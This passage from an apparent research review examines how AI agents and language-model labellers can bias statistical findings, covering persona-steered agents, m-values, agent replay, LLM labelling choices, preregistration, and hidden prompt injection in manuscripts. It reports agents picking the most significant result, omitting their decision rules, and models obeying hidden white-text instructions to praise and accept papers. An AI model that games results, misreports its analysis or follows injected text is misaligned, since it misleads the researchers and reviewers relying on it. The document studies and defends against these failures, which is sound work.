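Two features of Alizadeh's experiment would have hidden part of any effect. The researchers compared agents given an anti-immigration belief with agents given none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, which should roughly double the gap. They also told all the agents in Alizadeh's experiment that an earlier study had found no general effect, which is a cue against the anti-immigration belief.

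One could settle this by running Miao's personas on the same models with and without the reminders, and with and without a binding plan. If the gap disappeared without the reminders, belief alone would look much weaker than Miao and colleagues suggest. If the gap remained without the reminders but disappeared under a binding plan, feedback from earlier results would be the main cause. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that a belief can bias an agent that searches in rounds, sees the results of each round and picks one to report.

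The evidence on people is also divided. Bertran and colleagues cite the 73-team study and the original referee study as finding only a weak link between researchers' prior beliefs and their results, while the 2026 reanalysis found a clear one. The size of the link also depends on how the teams are sorted. Miao and colleagues sorted them by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, while Alizadeh and colleagues used their views on immigration policy. With that sorting, the average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations for the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 for the middle third, and 2 of 24 teams in both groups declared the hypothesis supported.

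### Changed facts and changed tone

A user may also give a model finished results and ask only what they mean. The analysis has already been specified, so steering can only affect the interpretation. Balani and Panda tested this by giving an unnamed model four invented summaries of results. One showed a genuine effect, and another showed an apparent effect that disappeared after controlling for response length, a confound. The other two showed no effect, one in a sample large enough to detect one and the other in a sample too small to tell.

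The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of summary and request, 480 in all. Two of the four requests were for a balanced or honest account, the third was to look only for weaknesses, and the fourth was to make the strongest case that the findings mattered. A model judge then compared each report with the correct interpretation and marked whether the factual conclusion had changed and whether only the tone had changed.

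| Results summarized | Critical request: facts changed | Critical request: tone changed | Supportive request: facts changed | Supportive request: tone changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| Confounded effect | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| No effect, large sample | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| No effect, small sample | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Under the balanced and honest requests, the facts changed in at most 13% of reports for any summary.

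The critical request made the model doubt a genuine effect. One reason it gave in its reports was that the effect was uniform in size across four groups of tasks, although consistency would normally support a result. Friedrich Spee described witch-hunters who similarly treated signs of innocence as evidence of guilt.

In most of the reports behind the 100% figure for the supportive request, the model did not claim an effect. It correctly noted the small sample, but then called the result a credible null even though the data could not distinguish a small effect from none. That is a factual error, but not the false claim of an effect that the request encouraged. Asking this model for good news made its tone warmer, but across all 480 reports the judge found only five that made the results look better than they were.

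In Balani and Panda's figures, about two thirds of the changed facts come from two combinations, the genuine effect under the critical request and the small sample under the supportive one. Most of the rest come from the small sample under the critical request, although the paper says the first two combinations account for nearly all the cases. The table also separates facts from tone less cleanly than it appears to, because the judge was supposed to mark a change of tone only when the conclusion stayed correct, but it marked nearly every critical report on the genuine effect as changing both.

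Reports on the confounded result were the most accurate, with no changed facts in 120 reports. The result's summary stated that the effect did not survive the control for length, so a report that claimed an effect would have had to contradict its source. An agent with the raw data doesn't have this constraint, because it chooses whether to run that control and whether to mention it.

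## Measuring how selectively an analysis was chosen

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no effect and somebody repeated the same analysis on new data. Because it is calculated as if the analysis were fixed, it can't reveal selective reporting any better than a review of the final report can.

Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It measures how often other defensible analyses of the same data give a result as extreme as the reported one:

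m(t<sub>0</sub>; Π) = 2 × min{ P(T(D, A) ≤ t<sub>0</sub>), P(T(D, A) ≥ t<sub>0</sub>) }

Here D is the observed dataset, and A is an analysis drawn at random from Π, a probability distribution over the analyses that pass a methodological review. T(D, A) is the result of running A on D, such as an estimate or a Z-statistic, and t<sub>0</sub> is the reported result. The formula doubles the smaller tail probability, as two-sided p-values do, because a reported result can be extreme in either direction.

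Suppose agents have logged 100 acceptable analyses of a question, and 2 of them have a Z-statistic at least as high as the reported one. The smaller tail is 0.02, and m is twice that, or 0.04. A result from the middle of the range would have an m near 1.

If an analysis were picked at random from Π, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 4% of random picks would therefore score 0.04 or less, so one m-value that small is only modest evidence of selection. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure the tail well. The standard error of the estimate is 2√(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or about 0.03, which is nearly as large as the m-value.

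### Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues estimate Π from agents' logs, in a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes personas for the question, two with opposite beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Several independent agents work under each persona and log every specification they fit.
3. Other agents repair faulty statistical inference and discard specifications with serious errors.
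4. The remaining specifications, equally weighted, stand in for Π.
5. The researcher finds where the reported result falls among them and doubles the smaller tail.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 were kept. The set cost about $100 and can be used to assess any number of claims about the same question. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so a defensible analysis could produce a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

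Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams. If these were random draws from Π, 5% would have m-values below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01, but the actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

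Standard errors that were too small in the human analyses could also explain these figures, without any selection. Every result outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, so the 13.5% and the 40% together imply that about 34% of the human results were significant. The same calculation gives about 30% for the agents. The human teams were thus only slightly more likely to report a significant result, but their significant results were more extreme, as would happen if their standard errors were too small. The agents' specifications had gone through a repair step for this problem, and Miao and colleagues describe no such step for the human ones. About a fifth of the human specifications also used a type of statistical model that the agents never fitted.

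When the researchers rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex running GPT-5.4, the human results came out in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The two versions also agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the results, but this is less impressive because a version that put no results below 0.05 would have agreed on 86.5%.

### Whose analyses count

The m-value depends on the personas and prompts used to generate the comparison, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) notes that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona could shift the distribution towards negative estimates. A result that had looked extreme would then look ordinary, although neither the data nor the report had changed. The existing distribution already has some of this problem, since two thirds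 of its runs had an assigned belief. These runs add steered results to the tails, so other steered results look more typical. Miao and colleagues include these runs because an agent with no stated belief might never try some legitimate analyses.

The same dependence affects any method that compares a result with a set of alternatives. Bertran and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to define a "reasonable" specification without rationalizing after the fact, and how to stop people from building the set of alternatives selectively.

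Newer models may also stop responding to the personas. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Miao's prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant results in the direction of their belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, none did. The average gap in Z-statistics was 4.5 for Sonnet 4.6, but for the newer models it was at most 0.4 and pointed slightly the other way. (Miao and colleagues give 5.7 in their text, but Gunsilius and colleagues read 4.2 from their chart.)

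This helps explain why experiments on stated beliefs disagree. The newer models received the same personas, reminders and ten rounds, so those features aren't enough to produce the gap. The choice of model matters more than the earlier comparison suggested. Gunsilius and colleagues also found respondents assigned to the wrong countries in the data file that Miao and colleagues had distributed, and rebuilt the file. The error doesn't explain the change, because Sonnet 4.6 showed a large gap on both versions and the newer models showed almost none on either.

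Another objection is that an unusual analysis may be the best one. The distribution Π reflects how often agents try an analysis, not how good it is, and the review only passes or fails it. If most agents overlook a confound, the one analysis that controls for it could be in the tail of Π. So a small m-value is better used as a reason to ask why the analyst made those choices than as proof of bias.

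### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a distribution of other analyses. It tests whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if that analysis had given a weaker result. This is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent once on the full data. It chooses an analysis, reports a p-value p and supplies the code.
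2. Draw many smaller datasets at random from the full one, and run the original code on each. Call a dataset favourable if the code gives a p-value of p or less, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. Restart the agent with the original prompt on some datasets of each kind, and let it choose an analysis afresh.
4. After each replay has committed to an analysis, ask it whether its statistical model and null hypothesis match the original ones. Call the share of matches a<sub>1</sub> for favourable datasets and a<sub>0</sub> for unfavourable ones.
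5. Correct the p-value:

corrected p = p a<sub>1</sub> / [p a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) a<sub>0</sub>]

If there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of p or less in a fraction p of datasets. The correction uses Bayes' rule to calculate the corresponding fraction among only those datasets where the agent picks this analysis. If the agent is equally likely to pick it whether or not the p-value is p or less, the correction doesn't change the p-value. The *selection multiplier* is the corrected p-value divided by the original.

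In one application, GPT-6-Luna received data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage increase, which covered 410 fast-food restaurants. The prompt requested the most statistically compelling finding that the agent could justify. The agent reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again on 143 of 1,135 favourable datasets (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%), so:

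0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) ≈ 0.043

The multiplier is 1.72. The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper 95% bound is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the researchers' stricter test, which uses that bound. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its own analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, for a multiplier of 1.00. In nearly all its replays, it did not lead with the most compelling result.

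Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on data with no effect and on data with a known effect. In one simulation, a fixed rule usually picked the smallest of six p-values. In the others, they had GPT-6-Luna analyse an invented employment programme or real studies with a placebo treatment, and prompted it for "one compelling, defensible finding".

| Data | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after replay |
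|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, fixed selection rule | 400 | 22% (calculated from the rule) | 4.2% |
| No effect, invented programme | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| No effect, real studies with a placebo | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% |

A test at the 5% level should find a nonexistent effect about 5% of the time, so the correction works well on this measure. Without the correction, other models also often reported a significant finding on the invented programme with no effect: Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. A significant finding from GPT-6-Luna under this prompt has a likelihood ratio of at most 100/98, so it is almost no evidence of an effect.

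The correction is often imprecise, though. On the invented programme with no effect, the agent repeated an analysis that had stopped looking significant on only 0.3% of unfavourable datasets. Even with 640 replays per dataset, the average 95% interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. In 19 of the 99 cases, no replay repeated the original analysis, and the method counts such findings as not significant. Replay also has to be repeated for every claim, whereas one reference distribution for m-values can be used for every claim about the same question.

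### What replay assumes

The method assumes that the original test would have been valid if chosen in advance, and that the data consist of independent units such as people, restaurants or countries. It does not cover time series. The agent must also return to the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely if the prompt is as open as "find me something interesting".

A more demanding assumption is that the agent favours significant results about as strongly on the smaller datasets as on the full one. Effects visible in the full data can disappear in a small sample, and the agent may then choose differently. Running more replays can't fix this mismatch. The theory guarantees a valid result only in the limit where the full dataset is very large and each sample is a negligible fraction of it, but in the researchers' immigration application each sample contained 16 of the 46 countries.

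Gunsilius and colleagues call another of their assumptions "trust your agent". The code must do what the agent claims, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately and judge matches correctly. The agent doesn't have to explain accurately why it chose the analysis, so the assumption can hold even when a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer, as often happens. A second model can check the description, and the researchers used a stronger model to check the matches in the restaurant data.

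### Two measures, two kinds of selection

In another test on the immigration data, the m-value and the replay method gave different results. A team that works with groups favouring more open immigration asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The model tried six measures of welfare support, and all six estimates were negative. It chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The p-value for that estimate was 0.0123.

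The agent repeated this choice on 79 of 500 favourable datasets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, for a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The m-value was 0.23, since about 12% of 811 analyses from agents given favourable, hostile and neutral prompts had a Z-statistic at least as low. Replay therefore detected selection even though the result's m-value was ordinary.

The selection also went against the team's interest. The agent led with the same finding in 13 of 20 runs under this prompt and in 11 of 20 under an anti-immigration version. The agent chose findings for their significance rather than to support a favoured conclusion, so this isn't motivated inference.

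The opposite failure matters more for steering. Replay detects choices that depend on the results, but an analyst who knows which conclusion each choice tends to favour can reach a preferred one without looking at the results. This would be feasible on the immigration data. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an estimate was positive, mostly from a description of the specification, and it reached an AUC of 0.92. An agent that always measured immigration by recent arrivals because it believed immigration was beneficial would make the same choice on every dataset, so its multiplier would be 1 and replay would leave its p-value unchanged. The m-value could reveal such an agent only if its result were extreme.

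### Preregistration and published prompts

An older remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see results. If the prompt specifies the whole analysis, the agent has nothing to select and the ordinary p-value is valid. Specifying the analysis in advance also makes real effects easier to find. When the invented programme raised employment by 6.2 points, a test specified in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for replay. That comparison assumes the plan named the right outcome. The programme affected only four of the nine outcomes, and only at the later of two follow-ups, so many plausible plans would have missed it. Gunsilius and colleagues object that full specification gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

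Agents also make preregistration easier to fake. A researcher using a public dataset could get results from an agent in minutes and then file the plan. Even if the plan is honest, someone needs to compare it with the report, because Claude Code mostly left its own decision rules out of its conclusions when a prompt asked for supporting results.

A variant of preregistration fixes a set of alternative analyses in advance instead of a single analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies it to 324 published papers. Agents first reproduce each paper's main estimate, and one agent then fixes the list of alternative specifications before any agent estimates them. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not test the treatment's effect on any outcome, and no agent may read published critiques of the paper. These rules prevent agents from choosing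 alternatives based on their results, but agents could still choose them based on the results they expect. The study then counts how many alternatives preserve the direction of the paper's claim.

Publishing the prompt, the model and its settings would expose explicit requests for supporting results, which have steered agents more reliably than stated beliefs. Other researchers also need this information to replay an analysis, and they need the prompts behind a published m-value to reproduce it. Even with these details, both become harder once a company changes or withdraws the model.

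But a harmless-looking prompt can still lead an agent to choose its analysis selectively. The prompt that led GPT-6-Luna to report significant findings on 98% of datasets with no effect also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The reports disclosed some of the problem, but rarely where a hurried reader would see it. Across four models, only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant main finding gave a p-value corrected for the number of tests in their first 800 characters.

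These corrections are unreliable because they depend on how many tests the agent happened to run. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave 0.053. In replays on smaller samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

A published prompt also doesn't show which earlier prompts the researcher tried and dropped. Replay assumes that there were none, or at least that the final prompt didn't depend on the data. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave an agent a menu of 108 regressions and told it to report one named regression whatever the result. The multiplier was 1.00 and the p-value stayed at 0.026, which is correct for an agent that makes no choice. But the named regression gave the most negative result of the 108 on the full data. If a researcher had run the whole menu first and then written the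 prompt, replay would have given the same multiplier and p-value. Detecting that would take a record of every session, including the abandoned ones.

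## Labelling texts until a hypothesis comes out significant

Replay and the m-value both take the dataset as given, but many social scientists now use a language model to produce part of it. They collect thousands of texts, write a prompt that defines a category, and use the model to label each text as belonging to the category or not. Then they test a hypothesis on the labels, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Changing the model or the prompt changes the labels, so the result can change even if the researchers fixed the statistical analysis in advance.

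Labelling errors don't always create false effects. If a share π of the texts truly belongs to the category, and the model finds a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

measured share = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

If the true-positive rate *s* and the false-positive rate *f* are the same in two groups, the measured gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). This shrinks real gaps but doesn't create a gap where there is none. False effects appear when the error rates differ between the groups.

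Suppose two groups have written 2,000 posts each, and 30% of each group's posts are hostile. A model finds 90% of the hostile posts in each group, but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in group A and 5% in group B, perhaps because group A uses more slang.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts found | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 140 of 1,400 | 70 of 1,400 |
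| Measured share of hostile posts | 34% | 30.5% |

The Z-statistic for the difference is:

z = (0.34 − 0.305) / √[0.3225 × 0.6775 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)] ≈ 2.4

The p-value is about 0.02, so group A looks significantly more hostile. A second model with the opposite error pattern would make group B look more hostile, with the same p-value. Both models label 91.75% of the posts correctly, so a researcher could not choose between them on accuracy. Collecting more posts makes the false result more significant, because the gap stays at 3.5 points while the standard error shrinks. With 20,000 posts per group, z would be 7.5.

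A quick check by hand would probably miss the problem. In a sample of 100 posts from each group, about 70 in each would be harmless, and the model would wrongly flag about 7 of those in group A and 3 or 4 in group B. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

If a researcher runs both models in this example and reports only the one that gives the desired answer, the bias comes from the researcher. Neither model favours a conclusion, because each labels one post at a time and the prompt doesn't mention the hypothesis.

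### Choosing among models and prompts

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can affect whether a hypothesis comes out significant. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with existing human labels and had 18 models relabel the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, to produce 13 million labels. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4o, and none is now among the strongest. The researchers formed 2,361 hypotheses by splitting the texts into two groups, by a keyword or by a recorded attribute such as the author's sex. They tested each hypothesis with every set of model labels and with the human labels, whose result they treated as the truth.

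A researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to detect it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one gave a significant difference in the opposite direction for 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the rate of possible false positives to 69.7% and the rate of possible false negatives to 68.1%.

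These *feasibility* figures count a hypothesis if even one of the 90 to 126 combinations gives the wrong answer, so they measure what a determined searcher could find, not how often a typical analysis goes wrong. A significant finding from such a search has a likelihood ratio of at most 100/94.4, or about 1.06.

Some of the 94.4% may not be false positives. A hypothesis with a p-value of 0.06 under the human labels counts as having no effect, although a real difference may exist. But this doesn't weaken the main result much, because some combination also gave the correct conclusion for more than 96% of the hypotheses of each kind, so a researcher could have reported nearly any of them as either significant or not significant.

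### How often honest use goes wrong

An honest researcher picks a model and a prompt without looking at how the hypothesis comes out. Baumann and colleagues estimated the error rates for this case by averaging over all prompts:

| Labels from | False positives | Real effects missed | Real effects reversed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
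| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Larger models did better, mainly because they missed or reversed fewer real effects. False positive rates varied much less with size. They were between 26% and 33% for all 18 models, and GPT-4o's was no lower than the smallest Llama's. Random labels produced few false positives because their errors were unrelated to the groups.

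With GPT-4o's labels, a significant result appeared in about 68% of cases with a real effect and 26% of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. A conventional test that detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false positive rate gives a ratio of 16. Estimates of effect size were even less reliable. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant effect, the estimate was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

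Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to find what predicted the errors. It explained 15% of their variation, and more than half of that (57%) came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference. The labelling task contributed 21%, the distance of the result from the significance threshold 10%, and the model's accuracy on the task 8%. Even a model and prompt that scored 93% on one task led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among the human labellers did not predict the errors.

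A change of prompt can reverse a result even though the prompt variables contributed only about 0.1%. Those variables covered only whether a prompt contained solved examples and how detailed it was, not how it was worded. The regression also measured average effects. If one wording gives a false result for one hypothesis and another wording does so for a different hypothesis, neither is riskier on average, but a researcher can still choose the one that gives the result they want. And where a better prompt helped by making the labels more accurate, the regression counted the benefit as an effect of accuracy, not of the prompt.

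Careful prompting may not improve labels much. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), adding a definition that matched the task raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and automatic prompt optimization changed it by at most 0.5 points. But definitions can still change the results. A Caltech summary of research on toxic comments reports that models labelled fewer comments as toxic under a narrower definition and more under a broader one. The models' stated confidence was about the same even when the definition was wrong for the task, so it couldn't be used to detect the error.

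### Newer evidence, and a defence of model labels

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, showed that overall accuracy is a poor guide to bias. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.0, labels with random errors and 85% accuracy gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate, but whose errors depended on the treatment, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

They also repeated two published studies with labels from eight models. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also gave a positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more in good economic news than in bad.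 Labels from some models reproduced this result, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave the opposite one. The original labels came from crowdworkers, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that those two models were wrong.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, go further and dispute that human labels should count as the truth. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven more reliable tasks, they agreed with one another at 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers agreed with one another at only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

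The models also matched people's labels less often on texts that people disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, they matched a third researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Rewriting the vague instructions for one task raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Much of the apparent model error may therefore come from ambiguous texts or instructions.

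This weakens the case for treating every departure from a human label as a mistake, but the problem in the worked example remains, because an agreement score doesn't show whether the disagreements fall more heavily on one group. Ambiguity is also unlikely to explain everything that Baumann and colleagues found, since they had dropped the texts on which human labellers disagreed (although many tasks had only one human label per text). Newer models may partly explain the more favourable picture, but no direct successor to Baumann's study has tested thousands of hypotheses with the models of 2026.

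For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive. If 5% of the posts in each group were ambiguous and the clear posts gave a gap of 3.5 points, the gap could lie anywhere between −1.5 and 8.5 points, so it would be unclear which group was more hostile. To avoid checking every text by hand, the researchers estimate ambiguity partly from disagreement among models and combine this with human checks on a random subset. The human checks are important because models that all misread the same slang would agree with one another, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that different models often make highly correlated errors.

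### What human labels can repair

If people label a random sample of the texts, researchers can estimate the model's errors and subtract them. In *prediction-powered inference*, one method of this kind, the corrected share in each group is:

corrected share = H + λ(M<sub>rest</sub> − M<sub>sample</sub>)

H is the share of positives in the sample according to the human labels. M<sub>sample</sub> is the model's share in the same sample, and M<sub>rest</sub> is its share in the remaining texts. The model's average errors appear in both and cancel out, so the estimate centres on what human labels would show for the whole group. The weight λ determines how much the model's labels count, and depends on how closely they follow the human ones:

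λ = [N / (N + n)] × Cov(human labels, model labels) / Var(model labels)

Here, n is the number of texts in the sample and N is the number of remaining texts. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), the corrected estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone if both numbers are large enough.

Suppose that people label 200 of the 2,000 posts in each group of the example, and their labels are used to correct the estimate based on the model's labels. On average, the correction removes the false gap of 3.5 points, but it raises the standard error of the gap from about 1.5 points to 2.9. The model's labels still help, because the standard error would be 4.6 points with the 200 human labels alone. The combination is as precise as about 490 human labels per group. But a real difference would have to measure nearly 6 points to be significant.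 The uncorrected analysis looked more precise only because it ignored the labelling errors.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. Using model labels alone, or adding human labels without a correction, gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced this to about 10%. *Confidence-driven inference*, a correction introduced in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), reduced it to the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. The method concentrates human checks on texts where the model is likely to be wrong, then adjusts for that choice. However, corrections of this kind missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did.

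On average, 1,000 human labels without any model gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. This is surprising if corrected estimates are at least as precise as human labels alone. One possible reason is that this precision is guaranteed only for large samples, and many of the categories in these tasks were rare. The comparison also favours human labels in the smaller datasets. One had only 1,599 texts, so 1,000 human labels already covered most of the data that defined the correct answer.

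*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reported more favourable results on four datasets, where two correction methods each came closer to the reference result, on average, than a small number of expert labels did. It measured the distance between estimates, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often the conclusion about statistical significance was correct, so a method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

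Human checks also need to cover the comparison the researcher wants to make. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that labelling online forum conversations with a model made it falsely appear that addressing someone as "you" caused a conversation to escalate. The paper recommends drawing a separate human-labelled sample from each part of the conversation that the hypothesis compares, and running placebo tests to see whether the model's errors follow the same pattern.

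### Committing to a model before its release

After correcting the labels, a researcher can still select among the results. Each corrected test has a chance of a false positive, and the researcher can repeat it with other models and prompts, or keep adding human labels until the result is significant. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* offers a correction that stays valid whenever the researcher stops adding labels, but it doesn't address choosing among prompts.

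Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy for this practice. The researcher preregisters the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which models qualify, then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet at preregistration. At the pace of releases between August 2025 and May 2026, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

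The researchers tested this on 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of pairs. The false effect did not recur with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs.

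Such effects can be arbitrary. In the review task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, but none when it received them one at a time. The five newest models never labelled more than about 2% as AI-written under any combination. However, this task has an unusually clear answer and doesn't test whether errors differ between groups.

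Most of the false effects in the food-log result were probably due to chance. With 100 pairs, random guessing would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable results reached. A false effect recurred with the next model in 27% of cases, hardly more than the 24% of all results that passed the 53% threshold.

Waiting for a new model protects against selecting a chance result or a quirk of one model, but not against an error that successive models share. If the next model also flagged more harmless posts in group A, the false difference would recur, and the preregistration would make it look more credible.

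## Documents that dictate their own assessment

Some writers try to influence a model's assessment of their text by putting instructions to the model in it, unlike the people who wrote the posts and manifestos in labelling studies. *Prompt injection* is text inside a document that a model follows as an instruction when it should treat the text as content.

An instruction placed in a manuscript works because the model receives instructions and evidence in one sequence. Markers separate the system prompt from the user's message, but the manuscript is usually inside the user's message, so they don't separate it from the review request. Developers have also trained the model to follow instructions, and it may follow a sentence in the manuscript that looks like one.

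### Hidden requests in preprints

On 1 July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Some requests were in white text on a white background. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Nair's *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (2026). Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such manuscripts and sorts the requests into four types, from blunt commands to detailed evaluation frameworks. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers, but he searched for known phrases and would have missed other wordings.

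The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a social media post from November 2024 and a paper from that December, both written to expose the possibility.

After the hidden text was discovered, one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were breaking a ban on AI. This defence is weak, because a hidden request for an unusual but neutral phrase would have caught the same reviewers without affecting their verdict. A request for praise benefits the author whenever nobody notices it. Lin treats the practice as research misconduct, as does ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in its 2026 policy.

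### Experiments on medical manuscripts

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Choi, Jun and colleagues tested three inexpensive models: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They made four versions of one urology paper, one without planted flaws and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Each model reviewed every version 30 times with and 30 times without hidden white text that praised the article and recommended accepting it.

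Under a neutral prompt, the hidden text raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. The abstract of the study's preprint, *Invisible Text Injection*, gives the range as 99.2% to 100%, and the lower figure would match 119 acceptances in 120 reviews. On a five-point scale, average scores rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude.

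When the hidden text was present, the models recommended accepting sound and flawed versions alike, so a recommendation to accept had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Without it, under the neutral prompt, they never recommended acceptance, even for the version with no planted flaws, so their recommendations also failed to distinguish the versions.

The published paper reports only one defence, a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism. It failed for Claude and Gemini, which still accepted every manipulated manuscript. GPT-4o mini accepted almost none, but it recommended only minor revisions for all of them and scored them higher than the clean versions.

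These figures come from a single paper, which is a narrow basis. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) used 180 manuscripts from cardiology and critical care, half preprints and half published articles. Four models first recommended accepting or rejecting each manuscript. The researchers then hid a request for the opposite verdict in each manuscript and asked again. Finally, they repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it.

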